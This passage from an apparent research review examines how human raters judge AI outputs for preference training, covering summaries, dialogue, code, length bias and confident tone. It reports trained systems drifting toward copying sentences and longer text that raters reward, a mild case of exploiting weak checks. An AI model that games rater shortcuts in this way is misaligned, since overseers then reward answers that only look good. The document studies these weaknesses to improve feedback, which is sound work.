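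This made judging the summary of a book practical, but raters could no longer see some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the system reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but a rater who has only the passage cannot know this. At higher levels, raters also depended on the summaries they were given, and they agreed less when those summaries were less coherent. The method saved a great deal of time, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether it made individual judgments more accurate.

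In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make shorter texts easier to compare. Their interface uses a language model to split each response into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, it splits a sentence saying that an actor has written and directed two short films into one claim about writing and one about directing. The interface lists the claims from both responses side by side, shows less relevant ones in lighter gray and draws lines between similar ones. Raters can still read the full text and can hide the claims. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses the design as a case study in how the display affects the quality of feedback.

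In a test, 160 crowdworkers each judged five pairs with this interface, which splits the text into claims, and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the label in the original dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, a difference of about 38 matches in 800 judgments. Judgments with the new interface took 18 seconds longer on average. Several participants said that it made comparison quicker. The recorded times contradict this, though splitting the text into claims may still have reduced the effort.

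The extra time might explain the improvement. No group spent an additional 18 seconds with the ordinary interface, so the study can't separate the benefit of seeing claims from the benefit of looking longer. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded participants who had rated themselves completely certain. They had expected this because, in a simulation with a language model as the rater, splitting the text helped most when the model's choices were least reliable.

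"Accuracy" here also means only matching the earlier label, and de Langis and colleagues, who used the same dataset, note that just one person had labeled each item. An interface could therefore raise accuracy by leading people to repeat that person's mistakes. The study used only ten conversations, so one or two that happened to suit the interface could account for much of the gain. The researchers had removed conversations that required specialist knowledge and pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words, so the study does not show how well the interface works in those cases.

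In a follow-up, 36 people used the full interface and two reduced versions, one without the lines between claims and one without the gray shading. They rated the full version most useful. But with it they made only one more correct judgment out of 108 than with the version without lines, and about four more than with the version without shading. These differences are too small to show that either feature improved accuracy.

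Splitting a text into claims also removes some of what raters are supposed to judge. Shi and colleagues say the interface is not well suited to judging coherence, tone or style, and one participant worried about losing the overall impression of a response. Raters also rely on software to select which claims to fade, and if it fades an important one, every rater who works from the list is more likely to miss it.

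A rater could quickly see from a list of claims that the two summaries about fleas disagree, but would still need the source to see that both are wrong.

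## What raters check in summaries, dialogue and code

Summaries, dialogue and code can all contain mistakes that a rater can't see by reading the text alone. To see that a reply in a conversation is wrong, a rater needs to know what the user said earlier, and a mistake in a program may show only when the program runs. Checking for these mistakes is slow, and a rater can instead look for copied sentences in a summary, read a reply without the earlier conversation, or judge code by how it looks. These shortcuts often give the same answer as a full check, so researchers may not notice that raters are using them.

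### Summaries and copied sentences

A summary can include a claim that isn't in the source, or it can leave out something important. A rater can check each claim by looking it up in the source, but has to read the whole source to catch omissions.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each text, raters picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, but the instructions didn't mention copying from the text.

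After training on 60,000 rater choices for each kind of text, the system copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, though nothing in its design favored copying. Three raters judged the summaries for each of 1,024 texts of each kind. The majority preferred the system's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

One of the news articles is about a solar-powered plane on a trip around the world. The human-written summary says in 27 words that the plane is stuck in China and is meant to prove the power of renewable energy. The system's summary copies two sentences from the article, 50 words in total, which also mention that the weather grounded the plane and that an overnight stop has lasted two and a half weeks. Many careful readers would prefer the copied version, so preferring copied text is not in itself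 a sign of careless rating.

One explanation from Ziegler and colleagues is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Before training on raters' choices, the model sometimes copied. Raters picked the copied summaries because they were accurate, so training made copying more common. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying system's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. Another version, trained on human-written summaries before it was trained on raters' choices, copied much less, and only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Its errors often came from swapping names or running separate sentences together. A rater who picked the copied summary would usually have avoided these errors, as the instructions required.

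But this does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers' other explanation is that copying is very easy to check. A rater only has to find the same words in the source, whereas checking a paraphrase requires understanding both the summary and the source. Raters who mainly looked for copying could therefore work quickly. The researchers failed to catch this, partly because raters were judging new summaries during training. By the time a quality check identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices.

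The Reddit results are the best evidence for the shortcut. Raters preferred a copy of the post's first three sentences to the human-written summary on 97% of posts. The opening of a news article usually contains the main facts, but a Reddit post may begin with a greeting or some background. Raters also preferred the copied sentences to summaries from the system trained on 60,000 human choices, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

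Raters may also have preferred copied summaries like the one about the plane because they were longer, or because people summarizing their own Reddit posts sometimes wrote a joke or a fragment. The researchers' accuracy check left out the human-written summaries, so it can't show how often raters passed over a good one.

How well raters can judge accuracy by looking for copied sentences also depends on the alternative to copying. In 2019 that was usually a weak model's paraphrase, which was often wrong. If a system paraphrases reliably, raters who use this shortcut will gain little accuracy and will reward summaries that are true but leave out the main point.

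Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing among four summaries with different faults. Raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real. Raters would also find it harder to rely on the shortcut of looking only for copied sentences, since they would then have little to write about what the summary leaves out.

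### Dialogue and the missing conversation

To judge a reply in a dialogue, raters need to consider everything said before it and what the user wanted, which may not be stated anywhere. They can save effort by reading only the latest exchange, and researchers sometimes require this to reduce the raters' work.

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how this affects the ratings. They took 40 conversations in which one person asks for a film and another, playing the part of the AI system, recommends some. Each conversation had 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each, only about 150 words in total. Crowdworkers judged one reply from each conversation. Some judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request. Others rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale and also saw the user's next message, which often showed the user's reaction.

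Siro and colleagues showed crowdworkers none of the earlier conversation, three messages of it or seven. Those who saw none rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. The researchers suggest that these raters had no evidence against a reply and gave it the benefit of the doubt. In one conversation, the user wants a dramatic love story but has already seen *The Notebook* and *Titanic*. A rater who sees only a later exchange has no reason to object to a recommendation of *Titanic*.

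Raters who are missing the same earlier messages in a dialogue make the same error, so their agreement with each other is not evidence against it. Raters who saw no earlier messages agreed more about usefulness (0.64 after correcting for chance) than raters who saw seven (0.56). Yet the two groups gave the same reply the same usefulness rating only about 15% of the time. If their ratings had been unrelated, and each point on the scale equally common, they would have matched about a third of the time. The missing messages must therefore have shifted the ratings in a fairly consistent direction.

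Raters who read more of the conversation may have agreed less because only they could tell when the system recommended a film that had already come up. Sometimes the user then said they would watch it, and it isn't obvious whether the repetition or the user's approval should count for more. When raters judged relevance, they did not see the user's reaction, and their agreement rose steadily as they saw more messages.

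Siro and colleagues then tried replacing the earlier messages with something shorter. Some raters saw the latest exchange along with the user's first request, which the researchers found by searching for phrases such as "looking for". Others saw a summary of the conversation or a statement of what the user wanted, both written by GPT-4.

| What raters saw besides the latest exchange | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
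|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed most on both questions when they saw the user's own first request. This worked partly because users in this collection tended to want the same kind of film throughout. The first request would be a poor guide if the user changed their mind, and a rater would not learn from it that the user had already seen *Titanic*. The researchers also warn that when raters agreed on usefulness after seeing the first request, the rating they agreed on may not have been the most accurate. The users never rated the replies, so the raters' answers could not be checked against theirs. With only 40 conversations, small differences in the table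 could be due to chance.

The researchers recommend the first request as a way to save effort, but they give no timings. They discarded and regenerated 15 of GPT-4's summaries for leaving out too many of the films. Raters also complained that GPT-4's summaries did not convey the user's emotions.

The crowdworkers in this study rated one reply at a time. In a pairwise comparison, leniency toward both replies would largely cancel out, unless only one of them repeated an old suggestion or contradicted something the user had said. The choice should then depend on the earlier messages.

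### Choosing between two programs

Raters can run code, which they can't do with a summary or a reply. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how well people choose between programs when the right answer is known. They hired 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, and showed them pairs of Python programs.

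In each pair, one program was better in a single respect. In the correctness pairs, one program passed a large set of tests and the other failed. In the efficiency pairs, one used fewer processor instructions. In the security pairs, an automated scanner had flagged a weakness in one program and none in the other. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority choice.

The developers averaged 7.8 minutes per pair, nearly twice the estimated time for a book passage and two summaries. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes, while judging efficiency or security took about nine. At California's minimum wage, three judgments of a pair cost about $6.10.

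Their accuracy was 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores hide some important differences, because Liu and colleagues counted a verdict that the programs were equal as half right. Taking the ties out of the published scores gives these figures:

| Property | Chose the better program | Called them equal | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
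| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.8% | 73.9% | 3.3% |

The developers picked the slower program in about one pair out of five when judging efficiency. They rarely picked the less secure program when judging security, but they saw no difference in nearly three quarters of the pairs. Even so, no developer reported low confidence on any of the three properties.

The developers seem to have missed security differences more because they didn't know what to look for than because the code didn't show them. Several language models of the time picked the safer program in over 97% of pairs just by reading the code, so a knowledgeable reader could have seen the difference. But a language model had written the safer versions and may have left traces that other models could recognize. Scanners also flag code that is harmless in context, so the developers may have been right to call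 some pairs ties.

The correctness score may also be too high because a person wrote the correct program in each pair and a language model wrote the faulty one. A developer who could tell human code from machine code could have chosen correctly without checking what either program did.

### What running a program settles

The developers' notes suggest that they felt surer about correctness partly because they could test it. A test shows conclusively what a program does with one input, and it can also show how fast the program handles that input if it is demanding enough to reveal a difference.

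Running the code is not always practical. Liu and colleagues point out that a program may be incomplete, or may need particular hardware and exact versions of other software. Even when a rater can run it, the result depends on which inputs the rater tries. If a fault appears on 5% of the possible inputs, a rater who tries ten at random will miss it 60% of the time. Good testers do better by choosing awkward inputs, such as zero or an empty list, but choosing them well usually requires reading the code.

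In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. A rater who tries one file inside the folder and another somewhere else will see the program behave correctly both times. But "/safedir2" starts with the same characters, so the program would open files in that folder too. A test would expose this flaw, but only someone who already suspected it would think to run one.

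Raters have to judge some qualities of code by reading it, because tests don't detect them. A program can give the right output every time and still be hard for another programmer to change, or contain comments that describe it wrongly.

### Finding bugs with a model's help

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well people find faults that someone else has hidden. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors were supposed to check that a language model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

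Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed programs like these. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per program, more than six times what the developers in the study by Liu and colleagues spent on a pair.

Even so, the human reviewers caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, and fewer than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. After reading the human reviews, the researchers thought the main reason was that people wrote fewer comments. They ranked gaps in knowledge second, for example of a particular Python library, and the difficulty of some bugs third. More time would probably not have fixed the gaps in knowledge.

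Inserted bugs may be harder to find than the mistakes raters usually see, but raters missed real mistakes in their ordinary work too. The researchers also ran their critics on real ChatGPT training data and identified hundreds of errors in answers that raters had marked "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, and the count doesn't give an error rate.

In another part of the study, reviewers started from a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. These reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model did by itself, but reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms.

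False alarms are hard to avoid, because longer critiques catch more real bugs and also invent more. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + w × number of passages criticized

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticizes three passages, while another scores 1.6 and criticizes six. Each critique's total is its score plus w for every passage it criticizes. The first critique ranks higher when w is 0, but the second ranks higher when w is 0.2, because the totals are then 2.6 and 2.8. Researchers can raise w when a missed bug would do serious harm and lower it when false alarms would waste too much of a reviewer's time.

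Reviewers who have a critique can check a reported bug instead of searching for one, which is usually easier. Contractors in the study who compared critiques also agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug, which fits this explanation. But reviewers who read the same critique may all accept the same invented bug. Assisted reviewers seldom added comments, so they may also have missed the same problems as the model.

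These reviewers were listing faults in a single program, not choosing between two. Comparing two programs may be easier, because reviewers can start by looking where they differ. CriticGPT dates from 2024, so its performance is weak evidence about current models. The evidence on what experienced people miss in 50 minutes is probably less outdated.

### When both programs work

Raters may also have to choose between two programs that both work. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected judgments on 2,944 such pairs from 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds. The programs in each pair differed mainly in how many comments they had, how far they were split into functions, how much time or memory they needed, or how readable they were. Raters saw on screen what the difference was,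 then marked their preference from 0 to 5, with no neutral option.

In a pilot, people judged about one pair of programs every 40 seconds. Developers in another study, who had to find out which program was correct, faster or safer, took almost 12 times as long. The two studies used different programs, but much of the extra time probably went into checking. Explaining a preference also takes time. Mokhova and colleagues allowed about ten minutes per pair when they asked raters to give reasons for their slight preferences.

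Two raters who judged the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If both had picked one of the six marks at random, they would have differed by 1.94. This comparison is approximate because it assumes that people use all six marks equally often. For comments the average difference was 1.93, so one developer's preferences predicted almost nothing about another's. Raters agreed more on readability, where the average difference was 1.49.

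Some of these preferences depend on facts the rater doesn't have. One program may be faster on typical inputs and another on the worst ones, so the better choice depends on which inputs the user expects. When the researchers examined 20 pairs on which at least one expert disagreed with the language model GPT-5, they found that the model's judgments and those of some of the experts relied on assumptions not stated in the problem. The raters in the film study had a similar problem when they could not see what the user had asked for.

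*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, about how they judge the output of AI models they try out. Correctness was the most common criterion, chosen by 92%. Clarity followed at 59%, and 41% chose fit with their workflow. A hired rater can judge whether a program written for someone else is correct and clear, but has no way of knowing whether it fits that person's workflow.

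Even the claim that both programs work may need checking. In one pair printed by Mokhova and colleagues, both programs calculate Fibonacci numbers, starting from the first, and differ only in that one has many more comments. Both are supposed to reject invalid input, but they test only for negative numbers. If someone enters zero, either program prints its error message twice and then crashes. In the heavily commented version, a comment beside the faulty test says that it handles incorrect input.

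The researchers compared the outputs of the programs they altered with those of the originals, but this can't reveal a fault that both versions share. A rater would find such a fault by running the program once with the right input, but would be reassured if they read only the comments. Liu and colleagues worried about this effect, so they removed comments when they tested language models as judges. When they put the comments back, one model's accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. They did not test this on people.

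### How the three kinds of text compare

Raters can find all the evidence they need to judge a summary in its source. A summary makes a limited number of statements, so a rater can check its accuracy by looking up each one. Someone with no special knowledge can do this for most Reddit posts and news stories. Deciding what the summary should have included takes more judgment but relies on the same source. The main obstacle is reading time, so it makes sense that the shortcut raters take is to read less.

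Raters had much less to read in the film conversations, where seven earlier messages came to about 100 words. But they lacked some of the evidence, because only the user could say whether a reply had been useful. They didn't need technical knowledge, though they did need to know something about the user. The first request provided some of this information in a single message, which suggests that choosing what to show raters can matter more than giving them more time to read.

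To judge code, a rater has to run the program or work out from the text what it does. A single test can give a clearer answer than discussing whether a reply was useful, but it covers only one input. Code also requires more knowledge than summaries or dialogue, and extra time does little to make up for a lack of it. Nine minutes should be enough to read two short programs, yet the developers saw no difference in nearly three quarters of the security pairs.

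## Length as a sign of quality

A rater can see at a glance which of two texts is longer, whereas checking a summary against its source or testing a program takes minutes. Length is often a sensible cue to quality, because someone with more to say usually needs more words.

People can mean three things when they say that raters favor length. They may mean only that longer texts win more often, which researchers can check by counting past choices. They may mean that longer texts win because they contain more information. To test this, researchers must measure the information in each text, and ideally compare texts of equal length that contain different amounts. Or they may mean that longer texts win even when they contain no more information. To test this, researchers must lengthen a text without adding anything useful and see whether raters like it better. In this report, a preference for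 longer texts is called a bias only when an experiment has held the content fixed in this way. Otherwise, the report uses the term "length effect" for the change in the chance of being preferred that goes with greater length.

### How often longer texts win

Stiennon and colleagues tried to keep length from affecting their results by asking for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens and using only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48. The system trained on raters' choices still learned to write longer summaries within the limit, and length explained about a third of its advantage over a system of the same size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. After controlling for length, raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, down about five percentage points.

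Those comparisons mix the effect of length with other differences between the writers. The researchers also looked at pairs in which the same system had written both summaries. Raters chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time for Reddit posts and 62% of the time for news articles. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 62% corresponds to a lead of about half a point. The effect may be larger for news because those summaries could be longer, so their lengths could differ more. On one set of Reddit pairs, the researchers chose the longer summary 56% of the time, about as often as the raters they had trained.

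*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analyzed Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations with an AI assistant. The chosen versions averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of 16 characters, or about three words. Each entry contains the whole conversation, so both averages probably include earlier messages that the two versions share. Those messages don't change the difference, but they make it look smaller relative to the length of the replies.

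An average difference also doesn't show how often the longer reply won. If the two replies in every pair differ by 30 words and the longer one wins 55% of the time, the chosen replies will be three words longer on average. If the replies differ by only ten words, the longer one has to win 65% of the time to produce the same average. The dataset also mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. A longer reply has more chances to include something harmful, so a preference for longer replies in the helpfulness judgments could partly cancel a preference for shorter ones in the harmlessness judgments.

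Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They attribute this to human raters, but public preference datasets often include choices made by language models too.

### Estimating the result at equal length

If one system writes longer answers than another, researchers may want to know how often it would win if the lengths were equal. Stiennon and colleagues estimated this with a regression, which can be written as

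P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log(length of A / length of B))))

Here a is system A's advantage at equal length, and b is how much length matters. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from 20 words to 40 counts as much as going from 200 to 400. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and only a remains.

Suppose raters compare systems A and B on 200 prompts. On 100 of them the answers are equally long, and A wins 60. On the other 100, A's answers are twice as long, and A wins 75. A's raw win rate is 67.5%. The formula fits these results exactly with a = 0.41 and b = 1, which gives A a win rate of 60% at equal length. The other 7.5 percentage points are associated with A's longer answers.

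In this example, a researcher could have looked at the equal-length pairs without using a regression. The regression is more useful when such pairs are rare, but its result then depends on the assumption that length has the same effect across the whole range. On news articles, for instance, systems trained on Reddit wrote summaries only about half as long as those from systems trained on news, so there was little overlap in length to check the assumption against.

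A more serious problem is that the regression can correct too much. Suppose raters ignore length and prefer the summary with more of the important facts, and each fact takes ten words to state. System A usually gives four facts in 40 words, and system B gives two in 20. On the few posts where they give the same number of facts, each wins half the time. The regression will therefore put A's length-adjusted win rate at 50%, even though A's summaries usually give twice as many important facts. Adjusting for length also removes the effect of the extra facts, because A needs the extra words to state them.

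Raters may have favored longer text when they judged summaries of news articles. They gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summary. The copied sentences were also about 50% longer, and their scores rose by 0.34 points for every extra 100 characters. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that the copied sentences would have scored 5.68 at the length of the human-written summaries, which removes about four-fifths of their advantage.

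The researchers then read a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them, raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, often because they were written as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten included information that wasn't in the article. Leaving out a key point makes a summary both shorter and worse, so adjusting for length hides part of the reason raters gave it a lower score.

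### When longer texts say more

Raters in the summary study were told to care about content more than brevity. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, with how well the summary represented the post first and conciseness fifth. Raters also scored summaries for coverage, or how much of the important information they included, and these scores correlated closely with the overall scores. The system trained on raters' choices improved most on coverage.

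One of the posts is from a 20-year-old who is taking a girl to the beach. The system trained only to imitate people summarized it in 25 words, and the system trained on raters' choices used 28. The longer summary adds that this is his first ever date, that he is cycling there, and that he is nervous and excited. Most of the extra length is useful, but the closing "Thanks!" tells the reader nothing, and the summary leaves out that he met the girl a few days ago.

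Raters also edited existing summaries to improve them. The published results imply that about three quarters of these edits made the summary longer. Since raters had nothing to gain from adding words, this suggests that many of the summaries were too short for the task, in which case raters had good reason to prefer longer ones.

The rating gain that went with longer text varied a good deal by source. In the news summaries, an extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.87 points for the larger system trained on raters' choices, but only 0.38 for the imitating system of the same size, even though its summaries were shorter to begin with, and 0.14 for the human-written summaries. If raters rewarded length for its own sake, these gains should be about the same. The figures are correlations, but they fit raters who respond to what the added words say.

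Hu and colleagues divide the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the chance that a judge will accept the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is how much information the response contains, and it usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the response could not have been predicted from the prompt.

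In a test of this division, GPT-4 wrote several kinds of answers to 805 prompts and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Biased, illogical or toxic answers usually lost to ordinary ones with about the same information mass. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

The detailed answers were both longer and more informative, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and information on GPT-4's judgments. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, because a paragraph of irrelevant facts is hard to predict from the prompt but doesn't help the reader.

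Human raters judged three of the comparisons. Hu and colleagues ran each of these twice, first against GPT-4's ordinary answers and then against answers of similar length, which GPT-4 had written to fit word ranges such as 0 to 200 or 200 to 400. The table shows how often each kind of answer won.

| What GPT-4 was told to write | People, ordinary opponent | GPT-4, ordinary opponent | GPT-4, adjusted by regression | People, opponent of similar length |
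|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| A detailed answer | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

When people judged the answers, win rates for detailed and concise answers differed by 51 points against ordinary opponents and by 26 points against opponents of similar length. Roughly matching the lengths therefore removed about half of the difference. The rest can't be attributed to content alone, because the length ranges were wide enough for a 40-word answer to be compared with one of 180 words. The matching also relies on GPT-4 writing equally well at every length, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting or expanding an answer can change its quality.

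They also use these results to argue against adjusting for length by regression. The adjusted win rate for concise answers was 35%, while people chose those answers only 11% of the time. But the 11% includes the length effect that the regression is supposed to remove. It makes more sense to compare the adjusted rate with how often people chose concise answers over others of similar length, which reduces the gap from 24 points to under 6. For detailed answers, the gap is 2 points.

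The answers meant to be detailed, relevant and logical have the largest remaining gap, at more than nine points. After adjustment they appear no better than ordinary answers, yet people still preferred them to opponents of similar length 59% of the time. This pattern would arise if the regression had removed some real quality along with the length. The comparison is only approximate, because the opponents were different texts.

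### The same content in more words

The most direct human test comes from scientific peer review. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomized trial that compared ten reviews, each of a different paper, with "uselessly elongated" versions. People with various roles at a scientific conference scored the reviews for quality. The researchers calculated the chance that a long version would score higher than a short one, with ties broken at random. If length made no difference, this chance would be 50%.

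*WarrantScore* (2026) reports that experts tended to rate the longer versions more highly, in a test of automatic measures of review quality that borrowed the same design. This is good evidence of a bias toward length, because the added text was meant to be useless and the evaluators knew the field. But ten reviews are a small sample, and peer reviews may be unusual. Authors often complain about short, careless reviews, so an evaluator could reasonably take length as a sign of effort.

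The evaluators also gave scores instead of choosing between two versions. Someone who saw the original and the padded review side by side might notice that they made the same points. Raters in human-feedback studies can rarely make such a direct comparison, because the two answers they see usually differ in wording and content as well as length. They also often skip the end of a response, so they may see that an answer is longer without reading enough to know that the extra text adds nothing.

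In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. They recruited 179 people online and showed each of them 40 questions with a language model's answers. The answer to a question stayed the same, but some people saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some saw a short one (24 to 34 words), and some saw only a sentence of about nine words giving the answer and how sure the model was. Participants then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

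People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than when it came alone, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations had different effects on confidence as if they had the same effect. But the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly picked pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that a participant was more confident in the correct one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

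Most participants didn't know enough to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of a bias than the peer-review trial, because the longer explanations contained more reasons. One question is what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. In one version, the short explanation is that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. The long explanation is that the carts now move together, and it includes reasons for ruling out other options. A reader who knew some physics would be right to trust the long explanation more.

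Across all the questions, though, the extra reasons didn't help people judge which answers were correct, so the added confidence was unjustified. The participants estimated probabilities rather than choosing between answers, but a rater asked for the more accurate of two responses will presumably pick the one that seems more likely to be right.

Padding an answer doesn't always earn it a better rating, at least when a language model is the judge. When Hu and colleagues pasted three copies of an answer together, GPT-4 usually chose the single copy over the tripled one. However, this repetition was easier to spot than ordinary padding.

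### When the shorter text wins

In the summary study, some raters edited summaries to improve them, and other raters compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version 76% of the time when it was shorter and 89% of the time when it was longer. The difference could reflect a bias toward length. But adding a missing fact may also improve a summary more than removing an unnecessary phrase does, and the study did not measure the size of each improvement.

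People may also choose a shorter answer because the question doesn't call for a long one. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to decide whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot was offensive. One answer discussed context and language for more than 500 words, and the other was less than half as long. People chose the shorter answer, and GPT-4 chose the longer one. The researchers selected this example to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often people and GPT-4 disagree this way.

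In other cases, the longer reply says more but would have been better without the extra content. Oprea and Bâra print a conversation in which a user wants pranks to play with a pen and complains that some of the assistant's suggestions don't involve one. The chosen reply, at 22 words, wrongly states that they all do and suggests nothing new. The rejected reply, at 43 words, describes a prank that makes little sense and ends with unzipping someone's clothes. It contains more information, but a rater concerned about harm would have reason to reject it.

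### Whether models favor length more than people do

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with those of human raters on pairs from the Anthropic dataset. People tended to favor longer replies too. When a person had chosen the longer reply, the models usually agreed, but when a person had chosen the shorter one, they agreed much less often. The researchers measured this difference as

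score = disagreement when people chose the shorter reply − disagreement when people chose the longer reply

A score of zero means that the model disagrees with people equally often whether they chose the longer or the shorter reply. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43. A score of 0.33 could mean, for example, that GPT-4 disagreed with people on 20% of the pairs where they chose the longer reply and 53% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favors long answers more than people do.

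But a judge with no bias could get a similar score if the human choices contain random error. Suppose the longer reply is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the worse reply 25% of the time whatever its length. People will then choose the longer reply in 60% of pairs and be wrong in 12.5% of those. They will choose the shorter reply in the other 40% and be wrong in almost 44% of those. A judge who always picked the better reply would disagree with people only when they were wrong, so it would score 0.31, the difference between those two error rates. It would also choose the longer reply more often than people did, but only because it made fewer mistakes.

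These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often the longer reply in the Anthropic dataset is really better. But each pair has only one human label, so random error must account for some of the disagreement. The score would be more informative if several people had judged each pair.

People and GPT-4 look much more alike in the results from Hu and colleagues, which average over many prompts. Against ordinary opponents, the win rates of detailed and concise answers differed by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when GPT-4 did. Against opponents of similar length, they differed by about 26 points for people and 27 for GPT-4. People and GPT-4 thus responded almost equally to length and detail taken together, though they may still have disagreed about individual pairs. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so neither study shows how current models compare with people.

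The edited summaries are a better test, because the person who made each edit was trying to improve the text. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained preferred the edited version 89% of the time when the edit made the summary longer, the same rate as people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Random error in the human choices can't easily explain this gap, because a judge that made fewer mistakes than people should have preferred the edited version more often in both cases.

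## Fluency, formatting and confident tone

A rater can see within seconds whether an answer is fluent, uses bullet points and sounds confident. Like length, these cues often correlate with quality, because people who know a subject tend to write clearly and hedge less.

How reliably a confident tone signals a correct answer depends on which system wrote the answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, usually asking them to express how certain they were. Answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time, and answers that sounded doubtful were right 32% of the time. Suppose a rater compares one answer of each kind and always picks the confident one. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, exactly one will be right in about half of the pairs, and in those pairs the rater will pick the right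 answer 71% of the time. The cue is helpful and takes no effort to use, but every rater who uses it will make the same mistakes.

Fluency may no longer be much of a cue. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers checked 900 responses for errors and found bad grammar or spelling in only about 1%.

### What lowers an overall score

The same crowdworkers looked for nine other kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals to answer. A different group scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misreporting of the source text lowered it much less.

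People who gave only an overall score had no particular reason to look anything up, so they may have missed the errors even if they cared about facts. When crowdworkers checked for specific errors first, their overall scores followed those errors more closely.

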